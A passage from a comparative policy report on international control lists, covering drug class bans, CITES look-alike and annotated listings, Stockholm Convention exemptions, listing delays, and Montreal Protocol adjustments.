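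Something similar happened with fentanyl. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* links the American and Chinese class bans on fentanyl analogues to the arrival of other synthetic opioids, including nitazenes. Two such episodes make coincidence less likely. They also suggest that substitution continues after a class ban, but that producers have to move further, from one family to another.

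Moving further may take producers longer, but it can be worse for users. Cychlorphine, an orphine, is more potent than fentanyl, and UNODC warns that test strips for fentanyl and nitazenes don't detect orphines. International control is still at the review stage, and WHO's expert committee had cychlorphine and a second orphine on its agenda in October 2026.

Some governments have tried to cover the next family in advance by defining drugs by their effects. Singapore told the Commission that it had done this since 2024, with exemptions for legitimate use. Producers then have little room to escape control by changing a drug's structure. But the authorities need evidence of what each substance does to the brain, which is harder to obtain than a chemical identification. Class bans based on structure don't require that evidence, and critics of the American fentanyl rule objected that it covered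 untested substances, including some that might be inactive or even medically useful.

### Species that look alike

CITES has a different reason for using classes, which is that customs officers may be unable to tell a threatened species from a common one. Article II lets the parties put a species in Appendix II, even if trade doesn't threaten it, when they must regulate it to control trade in another species. Under the listing criteria, this applies when goods from the two species look so similar as traded that enforcement officers are unlikely to tell them apart.

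The form of the goods matters because officers usually see dried shark fins, often mixed together in sacks, rather than whole sharks. The 2022 proposal on requiem sharks therefore named 19 species as needing protection themselves and covered the rest of the family as look-alikes, including the blue shark, which fishing fleets catch in very large numbers. Exporters now need permits for this relatively common shark partly because fins from rarer species could be hidden among its own.

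The EU made the same argument about young eels in 2025 and lost, after opponents pointed to rapid DNA tests. Such tests weaken the case for a look-alike listing if customs offices have the equipment and inspectors have time to use it. But they can also identify shark fins, so the tests alone can't explain why the parties accepted the argument for sharks and rejected it for eels.

Whole-family listings are common in CITES. Orchids alone account for well over half of the species in the appendices. The parties have also listed every parrot except four species, among them the budgerigar and the cockatiel, which breeders supply in large numbers. An officer who finds a parrot in a shipment can assume that it needs a permit unless it is one of those four. This is much simpler than checking the bird against a list of several hundred protected parrots, and a trader who claims an exception has to identify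 the species.

### What makes a class definition workable?

A class is easiest to apply when the people responsible can tell what belongs to it from information they already have. A laboratory can compare a molecule's structure with the chemical weapons schedules, and a paraffin producer can measure its raw material. But a customs officer looking at a cable can't see which paraffins are in its plastic coating. The Stockholm committee's disclosure rule makes the manufacturer supply that information, which helps only if it stays with the product along the supply chain.

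The members of a class also need to share the property that justified control. Regulators usually infer this from a few well-studied members, and this becomes less reliable as the class grows. This is why the American observer in the brominated dioxin debate suggested keeping only the variants with better evidence. CITES look-alikes are an exception, since the parties list them for their appearance and don't claim that they are all endangered.

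Legitimate use often determines how broad a class governments will accept. Schedule 1 can cover more than a million possible chemicals because almost nobody wants to make them. A ban on all PFAS would affect many industries, so it would need far more exceptions and face far more opposition. A broad class with a few named exceptions can work, as it does for parrots, but it becomes harder to apply as exceptions are added.

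Governments can use both names and definitions. British advisers reviewing the orphines recommended controlling seven by name and adding two generic definitions, according to *Circular 002/2026* (2026). The names give police and laboratories certainty about the drugs already in circulation, while the definitions cover variants that producers might try next. Japan combines the two methods on a larger scale, with 350 entries on its list of designated substances coming from individual listing and 2,125 from generic rules (MHLW's *List of "Designated Substances" in Japan* (2026)).

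## Which uses stay legal after a listing?

Most listings leave some uses of the item legal in one of four main ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits small quantities for a few purposes, while the drug conventions permit medical and scientific use in general. CITES can limit an entry to certain products or populations. The Stockholm Convention grants exemptions that usually expire.

| Treaty | What stays legal | Main limit | When the permission ends |
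|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective work | One tonne per country | No end date |
| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs | Medical and scientific use | Each government's yearly estimate of its needs | No end date |
| CITES | Trade in products or populations that the entry leaves out | The wording of the entry | When the parties vote to change it |
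| Stockholm Convention, Annex A | Named uses, in countries that register for them | Usually no limit on quantity | Usually five years after the listing takes effect |

### Small quantities for a few purposes

For most toxic chemicals, Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention permits any peaceful purpose, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The convention's Verification Annex lets governments use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks against real nerve agents. No country may hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

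The convention also limits where this work can happen. According to the OPCW, a party can have one "single small-scale facility", one other facility for protective work, and one or more for research, medical or pharmaceutical work. Each of the other facilities can make up to 10 kilograms a year. No reaction vessel in the small-scale facility may hold more than 100 litres. Inspectors can check a vessel's size in a single visit, but they need reliable records to check a year's output.

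The one-tonne ceiling is the same for every country and has never needed updating. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, so the ceiling mainly prevents governments from building military stockpiles and claiming they are for research.

The rules proved too strict for saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison that algae produce and shellfish accumulate. Laboratories need tiny amounts of it to test seafood and make diagnostic kits. Under the original rules, the sending and receiving governments both had to notify the OPCW 30 days before any transfer. The parties relaxed this requirement in 1999 through the simplified amendment procedure. For medical or diagnostic transfers of 5 milligrams or less, governments now only have to give notice by the time of the transfer. Saxitoxin stayed on Schedule 1, and the other restrictions still apply.

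### Medical use within national estimates

Article 4 of the 1961 drug convention limits the production, trade and possession of listed drugs to medical and scientific purposes. Each government's limit is its own estimate of its needs, rather than a fixed national quota like the one-tonne ceiling. A government that runs short can submit a supplementary estimate during the year. If a government sends no estimate, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) makes one for it.

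This system can adjust to changes in medical demand, but it sets a maximum and no minimum, so a government that imports almost no morphine breaks none of the numerical limits. The Lancet Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief, a group of health researchers, reported in 2017 that the world distributed the equivalent of 298.5 tonnes of morphine a year, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. It estimated that meeting the unmet need for pain relief would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices rich countries paid, so the price of the drugs explains little of the shortage.

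The 1961 convention also allowed temporary exemptions for traditional uses. When it joined, a government could reserve the right to permit coca leaf chewing, but it had to end the practice by December 1989, 25 years after the convention entered into force. People in Bolivia kept chewing coca after that. Bolivia's withdrawal from the convention took effect in 2012, and it rejoined in 2013 with a new reservation that permits traditional use. Objections from a third of the parties would have blocked the reservation, but only 15 objected.

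### Entries that cover only some products or populations

CITES entries often carry an annotation, a note that limits what the listing covers. Article I of the treaty allows these limits, since a "species" can be a single geographically separate population, and a plant's entry in Appendix II covers only the parts and products that the appendix specifies. The parties can therefore regulate logs without regulating seeds, or treat one country's animals differently from another's.

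An annotation can apply different rules to different products from the same animal. Several South American populations of the vicuña, a wild relative of the llama, are in Appendix II so that communities can sell wool shorn from live animals, while other products remain under Appendix I rules. This arrangement gives local people a reason to keep the animals alive.

A narrow annotation can also create a loophole. In 2013 the parties listed Siamese rosewood, a valuable furniture timber, but the annotation covered only logs, sawn wood and veneer. Traders could avoid the controls by exporting partly finished furniture, so in 2016 the parties extended the listing to nearly all wood products.

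That same year, they listed the whole rosewood genus and made the opposite mistake. Musicians and instrument makers suddenly needed permits for guitars and clarinets that contained small amounts of the wood. In 2019 the parties exempted finished musical instruments and their parts, along with other finished products containing up to 10 kilograms of the wood per shipment. Changing such an annotation takes the same two-thirds vote as a listing, so the parties can't correct a mistake until their next meeting.

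### How Stockholm exemptions expire

Under Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention, a party's registered exemption ends five years after the listing takes effect unless the party has chosen an earlier date, the COP has set another date, or the COP grants an extension. Once no party is registered for a use, no party can register for it again. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Exemptions*, the COP applied this rule to lindane as a treatment for head lice and scabies, and to several uses of PFOS.

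Annex B also allows "acceptable purposes", which have no automatic end date. The main example is DDT, which governments can use against disease-carrying insects when they have no equally effective and efficient alternative. In April 2025 many countries, particularly in Africa, told the COP that they still needed it for malaria control, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The COP agreed that DDT was still needed, but "only in a few specific settings", and decided to review the need again at its next meeting.

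### The exemptions of 2025

The review committee had recommended allowing seven uses of chlorpyrifos, but the COP allowed 22. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reports that some countries requested exemptions during the meeting, including Russia for rapeseed and Costa Rica for pineapple. The final list also includes maize and cotton, although the committee had rejected exemptions for both the year before.

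The figure of 22 understates the increase because it counts each crop once. The committee's recommendation covered six combinations of crop and pest. The adopted text in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) lists 58, including ten pests on soya beans and eight on maize. These limits may be hard to enforce, since a farmer who buys chlorpyrifos for wheat can easily spray it on something else.

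Governments that wanted the additional exemptions cited food security and a lack of alternatives proven in their own conditions. Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) objects that the committee's experts never reviewed the added uses. Both points may be true. The committee can miss a local need, but a contact group handling dozens of requests in a few days can't check whether each need is real.

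The chlorpyrifos listing is due to take effect on 16 December 2026, except for parties that have opted out or chosen the opt-in. Under the five-year rule, its exemptions would end in December 2031.

Some of the exemptions for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins last much longer:

- **Construction.** Builders can keep using flexible PVC that contains the chemicals, except for flooring in indoor spaces without a commercial use. Cables, window sealants and waterproof coatings are also exempt.
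- **Metalworking fluids.** Companies can use them for certain heavy-duty processes until 2036.
- **Defence.** Exemptions for devices that produce smoke, light or sound, and for heat-resistant coatings on military and space equipment, can run until 2041.
- **Repairs.** Most exemptions for replacement parts end in 2041 or when the product goes out of service, whichever comes first. Paint for repairing military and space equipment can stay legal for as long as the equipment is in service, subject to a review by 2041.

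At the end of the meeting, the EU asked the other parties to stop adding exemptions that the committee hadn't reviewed. An observer pointed out to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the EU had itself asked for defence exemptions for these paraffins.

The COP stayed closer to the committee's advice on long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids. The committee had recommended exemptions for semiconductors in replacement parts and for vehicles no longer in production, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), and the COP adopted much the same list. The number of exemptions seems to depend partly on how many countries still use a chemical. Farmers across much of the world use chlorpyrifos, whereas these acids had fewer remaining uses.

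South Korea asked for more time to use firefighting foams containing PFOA and PFOS. It had already banned their manufacture, import and sale but still had stockpiles, according to the European Union. Several parties worried about setting a precedent, so the COP extended the deadline only for South Korea, from June 2026 to June 2030.

### Why the COP reopened the UV-328 listing

The airline industry assured the review committee assessing UV-328, a plastics additive, that manufacturers were already switching to alternatives in sealing tapes and adhesives. The COP listed the chemical in 2023 without an exemption for aircraft. UV-328 then turned up in these products on nearly 4,000 planes destined for more than 60 countries. Each plane contained only 8 or 9 grams, about 35 kilograms in total.

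Countries awaiting new planes risked breaking the convention when the planes arrived. To avoid this, several parties had opted out of the whole UV-328 listing, which also freed them from its rules on cars, coatings and other products. Ethiopia proposed a new exemption for aircraft. The European Union supported it, provided it was as short as possible and lasted no more than five years.

Opponents worried more about the precedent than about the 35 kilograms. The COP had never reopened a listing to add an exemption, and IPEN (2025) warned that no listing would ever seem final again. In *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Krishnamurthy that larger economic interests in the airline business appeared to be behind the request.

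On 9 May 2025 the COP approved the exemption, which covers use but not production and expires by the end of 2030. Parties that rely on it must register and have been asked to report each year on quantities and their progress towards ending the use. They can apply the exemption provisionally before the amendment takes effect. In a linked decision, the COP "strongly urges" parties not to use the amendment procedure to add exemptions after a listing.

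The linked decision is only a request, and any party can still propose another amendment. The airlines also got their exemption despite the wrong information, which gave industry little reason to be more careful. But refusing the exemption would have hurt countries that had misled nobody, and might have led more of them to reject the listing altogether.

Few governments seem to have needed the exemption so far. The Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* for UV-328 lists five parties: Brazil, New Zealand, South Africa, Trinidad and Tobago, and Türkiye. Only Trinidad and Tobago has registered for the aircraft use, and Ethiopia isn't on the register.

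### How many exemptions last?

Most of the older exemptions have ended. The table gives examples from Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions*.

| Chemical | Parties whose exemptions ended | Example of yearly quantity | Last one ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endosulfan, an insecticide | China, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Zambia | 66 tonnes (Costa Rica) | December 2019 |
| HBCD, a flame retardant in building insulation | Brazil, China, Czechia, EU, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye | 13,000 tonnes (EU) | December 2021 |
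| Pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative | Mexico | 6,800 tonnes, nearly all for export to the United States | December 2021 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | China, Vietnam | 15,000 tonnes (Vietnam) | December 2023 |

None of these chemicals appears in the Stockholm Convention's *Registers of Specific Exemptions for chemicals listed in Annex A*, which has eight entries with exemptions still available, not counting the three chemicals listed in 2025. Extensions are also rare. South Korea is the only party to have used the current extension process, according to the Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*.

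Endosulfan is the closest precedent for chlorpyrifos. The decision to list it, as published by the Government of Canada, also allowed its use on specified crop-pest combinations. Zambia registered to use it on 14 crops and Guatemala on coffee alone. All the registrations recorded as expired had ended within nine years of the COP's decision. If chlorpyrifos follows the same course, the long list of permitted uses agreed in 2025 will matter less than its critics fear.

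Many governments gave no quantities in these records, and an expired registration doesn't prove that factories stopped using the chemical. The exemptions for short-chain paraffins may also have ended partly because companies switched to medium-chain paraffins, a close substitute.

The low number of extensions is also becoming less useful as a measure, because the COP now sets some end dates well beyond five years. New Zealand's exemption for certain UV-328 replacement parts can run until the end of 2043, so the country has no reason to request an extension soon.

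### Do exemptions hollow out a ban?

Critics say that late exemptions make the expert review pointless. A company that expects its government to win an exemption at the COP has little reason to give the committee detailed information or pay for alternatives. The chlorpyrifos list supports this criticism, since requests that the committee had not accepted succeeded at the COP a few months later.

Defenders of exemptions reply that governments wouldn't otherwise agree to list widely used chemicals. This is probably true of listing by consensus, but the COP can also list a chemical by a three-quarters vote. Governments that still needed the chemical could then opt out. So the alternative to a listing with exemptions is often a stricter listing that binds fewer of the countries using the chemical.

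An exemption is usually better than an opt-out in that situation. A party with an exemption must stop all other uses, put its name on a public register and end the exempt use by a deadline, whereas a party that opts out has none of these duties under the listing. A missing exemption can lead governments to reject an entire listing, as some did with UV-328 over a few grams per aircraft.

But that argument doesn't justify every exemption. The COP banned PFHxS in 2022 without any exemptions, and some of the chlorpyrifos requests came from governments that might have accepted the listing anyway. The parties could require new requests to go back to the committee and grant a short provisional exemption in the meantime. Countries with a real need could then keep using the chemical while the experts checked their evidence, and companies would gain less by waiting until the COP to ask.

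## How fast can a treaty list change?

Updating a treaty list to cover a hazard can take from about two years to more than ten. The slowest stage differs from treaty to treaty. Several treaties have a faster procedure for urgent cases, but governments seldom use it. The main exception to this slow pace is the list of drugs banned in sport, which changes every year.

### Where the time goes

| Listing | Noticing the hazard | Expert review | Waiting for a decision | Entry into force | Total |
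|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents | 7 months from the Salisbury attack | 3 months | 10 months | 6 months | 2 years 3 months |
| Brorphine, a synthetic opioid | About 2 years from its appearance in 2019 | A few months, ending in October 2021 | 5 months | On receipt of the notice, which took about 2 months for the opioids listed in 2023 | About 3 years |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | Not counted | 10 years | About 7 months | 19 months | About 12 years |
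| Fenthion, a pesticide | Not counted | Not counted | 10 years | Set by the decision | More than 10 years |

The totals for the last two chemicals are too low because the count for the paraffins starts only with the committee's review, and the count for fenthion starts only in 2015, when the Rotterdam parties accepted that it met the criteria.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the paraffins' ten-year review partly to their widespread use, which suggests that commercial use can slow a listing even at the expert stage. Chlorpyrifos moved faster under the same treaty. The committee went from screening to a recommendation in 32 months, and the COP decided seven months later. The listing took effect 19 months after that decision.

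The Rotterdam COP met four times between 2015 and 2025 without reaching consensus on fenthion, so the delay was not caused by waiting for a meeting. Russia's objection accounts for about eight of the ten months before the decision on the nerve agents.

The slow step in listing a new synthetic opioid is getting it reviewed by WHO's expert committee. Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma (2014) report in *Scheduling in the international drug control system* that a shortage of money once kept the committee from meeting for six years, although it should meet at least every two years. It has met about once a year since 2012.

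Listings also take time to come into effect after the vote. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted in March 2023 to list four opioids under the 1961 convention, and according to UNODC the decision took effect on 17 May. Listings under the 1971 convention take longer. The Commission listed hexahydrocannabinol in March 2025, but the Secretary-General did not send the notice until 9 June, and the 180-day waiting period ended on 6 December, according to EUDA's *New Substances 2025* (2026). For the Stockholm listings of May 2023, the notice alone took about nine months. The delay after a vote is probably the easiest to cut, because the experts have finished their work and the parties have already decided.

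Changes to the CITES appendices take effect quickly, but the parties meet only about every three years, as the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026) notes. A government that misses the deadline for proposals may have to wait for the next meeting. The parties sometimes delay a change to give traders time to prepare. Some listings adopted in November 2022 took effect a year later, according to CITES's *Amendments adopted at CoP19 entered into force on 25 November 2023* (2023).

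### Delays across hundreds of species

In *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species* (2019), Frank and Wilcove studied 958 species that the IUCN's Red List, a catalogue of extinction risk, identifies as threatened by international trade. To measure the delay, they compared when the Red List identified each species with when CITES protected it.

CITES did not protect 28% of the species in the sample, according to UChicago News' *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process*. In total, 62% had either waited up to 19 years for a listing or were still waiting, some after 24 years, which implies that about a third of the sample was listed late. The pattern was the same for the most threatened species. But CITES had acted first for 36% of the sample, according to European Scientist's *Delays in wildlife trade bans are placing hundreds of species at risk*.

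Frank and Wilcove wanted threatened species on the Red List to receive CITES protection almost automatically. Challender, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Don't overlook CITES criteria*, object that the two systems use different tests. A species may be on the Red List mainly because of habitat loss, and fail the CITES criteria because trade is only a minor threat to it. Several of these critics worked for the IUCN or the CITES secretariat and so had an interest in defending the existing process, but their point is sound. Some of the 271 species that Frank and Wilcove counted as a backlog may not belong in the appendices.

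The critics also note that only a party can propose a listing. A species that no government proposes can therefore go unlisted indefinitely, however good the evidence is. This part of the delay comes before any CITES procedure begins, so faster voting wouldn't shorten it.

The European Commission reviewed the EU's own system for controlling drugs in 2011. According to Hallam and colleagues, an EU-wide ban took at least two years, partly because officials assessed substances one at a time. The Commission proposed a ten-month procedure, with power to take a suspect drug off the market for a year while experts assessed it.

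### Provisional control of drugs

Under Article 3 of the 1961 drug convention, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can order every party to apply Schedule I controls to a new substance while WHO is still reviewing it. The Commission can act on the information in the notification, so it may have little evidence. These provisional controls last until the Commission makes its final decision, with no fixed expiry date. If WHO then advises against listing, they should end.

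The 1971 convention has a weaker version of provisional control. Its text only requires the parties to "examine" the possibility, and each can decide not to apply it (FCDO 1993). UNODC said in 2013 that the most the Commission could do under this convention was pass a resolution asking governments to act.

Governments had hardly used either procedure by 2014. Hallam and colleagues found one earlier case, in 1981, when governments seriously considered provisional control of the painkiller pentazocine but decided against it. They listed the drug in the normal way in 1984. In March 2014 Britain asked for provisional control of mephedrone, a stimulant, under the 1971 convention. A year later the drug came up for an ordinary vote, with a recommendation from WHO, according to CND Blog's *CND Day 1* (2015).

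Britain's main evidence was that mephedrone was widely used and that reported use in Britain had fallen by two-thirds after a national ban. Hallam and colleagues reply that the ban may not have caused the fall, since fashions in these drugs change quickly. They worry more generally that provisional control comes before any medical review. Their concern is reasonable, because the first evidence in such cases comes from the government that wants the ban.

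The procedure also saves less time than it once did. WHO's committee now meets about once a year, so provisional control would typically bring a ban forward by a year at most.

### CITES votes by post

Article XV of CITES lets a party propose a change to Appendix I or II by post at any time, instead of waiting three years for the next meeting (LexMea, *CITES Convention*, 1973). The other parties have 60 days to comment and then 30 days to object. If nobody objects, the change takes effect 90 days later, so the process can take little more than six months.

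A single objection forces a postal vote. At least half of the 185 parties, or 93, must reply within 60 days, and the proposal needs the usual two-thirds majority. If too few reply, the proposal goes to the next COP. For marine species, the secretariat must also consult the international bodies that manage them.

Parties appear to use this procedure rarely. Low turnout is one likely obstacle, since a government with no interest in a species has little reason to reply. A postal vote also rules out the kind of bargaining that saved Tajikistan's hyena proposal in 2025, when the country asked for a milder listing during the meeting.

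A listing made by post has to meet the same criteria as any other and, like any other, stays in force until the parties vote to remove it. Governments can still enter reservations. The procedure saves time without lowering the standard of evidence, but it gives opponents less chance to argue their case in person.

### Emergency measures at sea

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 requires governments to adopt emergency measures when a natural event badly damages a fish stock or when fishing seriously threatens one. These measures must be temporary and based on the best scientific evidence available.

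The new agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, which took effect in January 2026 and is too new to have much of a record, has a similar rule. *Article 24* (2025) directs its COP to adopt emergency measures when a natural phenomenon or a human-caused disaster has caused serious or irreversible harm to marine life, or is likely to. The measures can last two years at most, and the COP must reconsider them at its next meeting. Singapore proposed letting the president call a virtual meeting to adopt them, according to the United Nations' *Rule 52bis Intersessional decision-making in respect of emergency measures* (2025).

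The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's experience suggests that a treaty body can bring a meeting forward by months but still have to wait for the scientific evidence it needs. In November 2020 the commission scheduled an emergency meeting for the following March because fleets were overfishing yellowfin tuna. In January its scientists advised keeping the existing measures until they had finished a new stock assessment, and the commission followed this advice (Saving Seafood (2021)).

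The same commission later acted quickly, voting at a special session in February 2023 to restrict the floating devices that fleets use to attract tuna. But so many members then objected that, by August, the measure no longer bound even those that had accepted it.

### A list that changes every year

UNESCO's anti-doping convention reverses the usual voting rule. After the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) revises the list of prohibited substances and methods, UNESCO's Director-General sends the changes to the parties, who have 45 days to object. The changes pass unless two-thirds of all parties object, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2012). With 190 parties, blocking a change would take 127 objections.

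An approved change takes effect 45 days after a second notice. A government can opt out by writing to the Director-General before then, in which case it stays bound by the old list. The parties can do all this in writing, without waiting for their conference, which meets every two years.

Amending the convention's main text is far slower. Half the parties must agree within six months to put a proposal on the agenda. Two-thirds of those voting must then adopt it, and two-thirds of all parties must ratify it.

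WADA can add a substance to its list if it meets two of three tests: it could improve performance, it could endanger the athlete's health, or using it would violate the "spirit of sport". The last test is a value judgement, and WADA doesn't have to prove that a drug both works and causes harm. The list also covers many drugs it doesn't name. The 2012 version banned any drug that no health authority had approved for human use, and several of its categories included substances with a similar structure or effect.

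A listing has no expiry date, but the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) can drop it from the next year's list if the evidence changes. Until then, athletes bear the consequences of any mistake in the list. After WADA banned the heart drug meldonium from January 2016, many athletes tested positive. That April, WADA acknowledged that it lacked clear evidence on how long the drug stayed in the body, so some of those athletes might have stopped taking it before the ban.

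Governments can accept such a fast procedure partly because they have to do little when a substance is listed. They must take measures "where appropriate" to restrict the supply of banned substances, and they can't let those measures block legitimate uses such as medicine. A listing therefore threatens few export industries, whereas a pesticide manufacturer facing a similar rule would have much more to lose.

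### National bans within weeks

National governments can act much faster on new drugs. In the United States, the attorney general can place a substance in the strictest schedule after 30 days' notice if this is needed to avoid "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order lasts two years and can be extended for a third. Officials need evidence of abuse and of a risk to public health, but not the full scientific review that a permanent listing requires. British ministers can ban a drug temporarily for up to 12 months while their advisers study it.

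In principle, these deadlines make the government re-examine the evidence. If the full review doesn't support control, the temporary ban expires or the government withdraws it. But legislators can keep extending a ban, as Congress did with the temporary American control on fentanyl-related substances before making it permanent.

New Zealand tried a different approach in 2013, requiring sellers to prove that a new recreational drug was low-risk before selling it. Delay then cost sellers money instead of exposing the public to the drug. Hallam and colleagues call the law promising but note that the government soon changed course.

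A national ban can be quick mainly because it doesn't need other countries' consent. Without that consent, it can't stop a factory abroad from making the drug.

### What does speed cost?

A mistaken listing can be hard to undo. In 2006, WHO's experts recommended that dronabinol, a form of THC used to treat nausea in cancer and AIDS patients, move to a less strict schedule of the 1971 convention. The Commission declined to vote in 2007. When it voted in 2014, nine members supported the change, which needed 36 votes. A provisional listing that lasted until the members agreed to remove it could meet the same resistance.

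Applying controls automatically from the date of a request does the most harm when the item has an important legitimate use. If the controls China wanted on ketamine had taken effect this way, hospitals could have lost the anaesthetic before WHO's experts had given their advice. A fixed expiry date and an exemption for medical use would reduce that risk, though hospitals would still face extra paperwork.

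Waiting can also do harm, and a temporary measure is easiest to justify when that harm would be irreversible, as with a species close to extinction. But most of the long delays in the table would have happened even with a faster timetable. A postal vote wouldn't have got fenthion listed sooner, because the objectors could have refused by post as easily as in Geneva. Provisional control might have covered the paraffins during their ten years in committee, but governments that wanted to keep using them would first have had to accept a procedure that allowed such control.

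## How have agreements revised numerical limits?

Governments have revised numerical limits mostly by consensus, tightening some and loosening others. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly brought forward the dates for ending the use of chemicals that harm the ozone layer. Members of two export control groups, COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement, have kept raising the speed above which a computer needs an export licence, because ordinary machines kept reaching the limit.

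Governments can raise or lower a numerical limit in small steps, whereas a chemical is either listed or not. This makes bargaining easier, since governments that disagree can settle on a figure in between. But a numerical limit can also go out of date as technology improves. A computer that counted as a supercomputer in the early 1990s would be slower than a modern phone, while sarin is as deadly now as when governments listed it.

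### Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol's parties use adjustments to change the quantities and deadlines for substances the treaty already controls. To control a new substance, they need an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

Under the current treaty text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the parties must base adjustments on regular expert assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes separate majorities among the developing countries and among the other parties. The adjustment then binds every party, normally after six months.

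The original 1987 version of the article, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so a few large consumers could have blocked an adjustment. According to the Ozone Secretariat, an amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. Developing countries used relatively little of these chemicals at the time, so the change gave them much more power as a group.

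### How the limit on CFCs fell to zero

The protocol's first targets included five CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the 1987 text, each developed country was to freeze its consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989 and halve it by the end of the century. Two adjustments then replaced the halving with a ban. The table gives the consumption limit for developed countries in selected years, as a percentage of the 1986 level.

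| Year | 1987 text | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The 1990 schedule was briefly looser than the one it replaced. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* has no equivalent of the 20% cut that had been due in July 1993. But it required the parties to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* brought the end date forward by four years, to 1996, while allowing further production for uses that the parties agreed were essential.

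According to the FCDO's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991), the London adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting. The London amendment, which added other chemicals, required ratification and took effect in August 1992.

Replacing a 50% cut with a complete phase-out is a large change to make without ratification. Governments probably accepted it because developing countries got help in return. Those countries had an extra ten years to comply, and the London meeting set up a fund to pay their additional costs. The parties gave that fund $965 million for 2024–2026. Substitutes were also becoming available, so companies that sold them had a reason to support an earlier ban.

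The parties later used adjustments in the same way for other chemicals:

- **Methyl bromide**, a fumigant, was due to end in developed countries in 2010 under a 1995 adjustment. Two years later the parties moved the date to 2005, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.
- **HCFCs**, which replaced CFCs in many products, were due to end in developing countries in 2040. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal at the Nineteenth Meeting* moved this to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing existing equipment until 2040.

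The HCFC adjustment also corrected a weakness in the baseline. Developing countries' consumption was to be frozen in 2016 at its 2015 level, so a country could have raised its limit by using more HCFCs before then. The adjustment changed the baseline to the average for 2009 and 2010, which left far less time to increase use.

A few changes have loosened the rules. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*, adopted in 2018, kept countries' remaining HCFC allowance the same size but let them use it for servicing fire protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns.

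### How often did the parties need a vote?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, apparently without voting on any of them. Grist reports that the parties never voted on anything until 2016. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) suggests that they had still never voted by 2026. At the July meeting, the head of the secretariat hoped to avoid a vote on committee seats, which "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", and the parties then filled the seats without one. The two accounts disagree about whether the parties voted in 2016, but both imply that the six rounds of adjustments up to 2007 passed by consensus.

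The voting rule may still have helped. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that consensus works only because of the threat of a vote. Her claim is plausible but hard to test with this treaty, because the parties would also have avoided voting if they had agreed without that threat.

### Why HFCs needed an amendment

HFCs replaced HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol didn't cover them, so the parties needed an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali in October 2016.

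The FCDO's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) requires most developed countries to cut their HFC consumption to 90% of a baseline from 2019, and then in steps to 15% from 2036. Developing countries start later and finish in 2045 or 2047. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect in January 2019, but it binds only the parties that have ratified it.

By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 were still outside the new limits ten years after the Kigali meeting, whereas an adjustment would have bound them within months. Even so, world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

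Countries that stay out will also find it increasingly hard to trade HFCs, because parties to the amendment must stop trading them with non-parties from 2033. HFCs now have their own annex, so the parties can tighten the limits by adjustment. A government that ratifies today therefore accepts that others may later speed up the schedule without its consent.

### Computer limits under COCOM and Wassenaar

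COCOM was a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc. It closed in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China. It isn't a treaty and has no conference of the parties, but its members revise a shared control list by consensus, usually at a plenary meeting each December. Each government then puts the changes into its own law and decides on licences itself.

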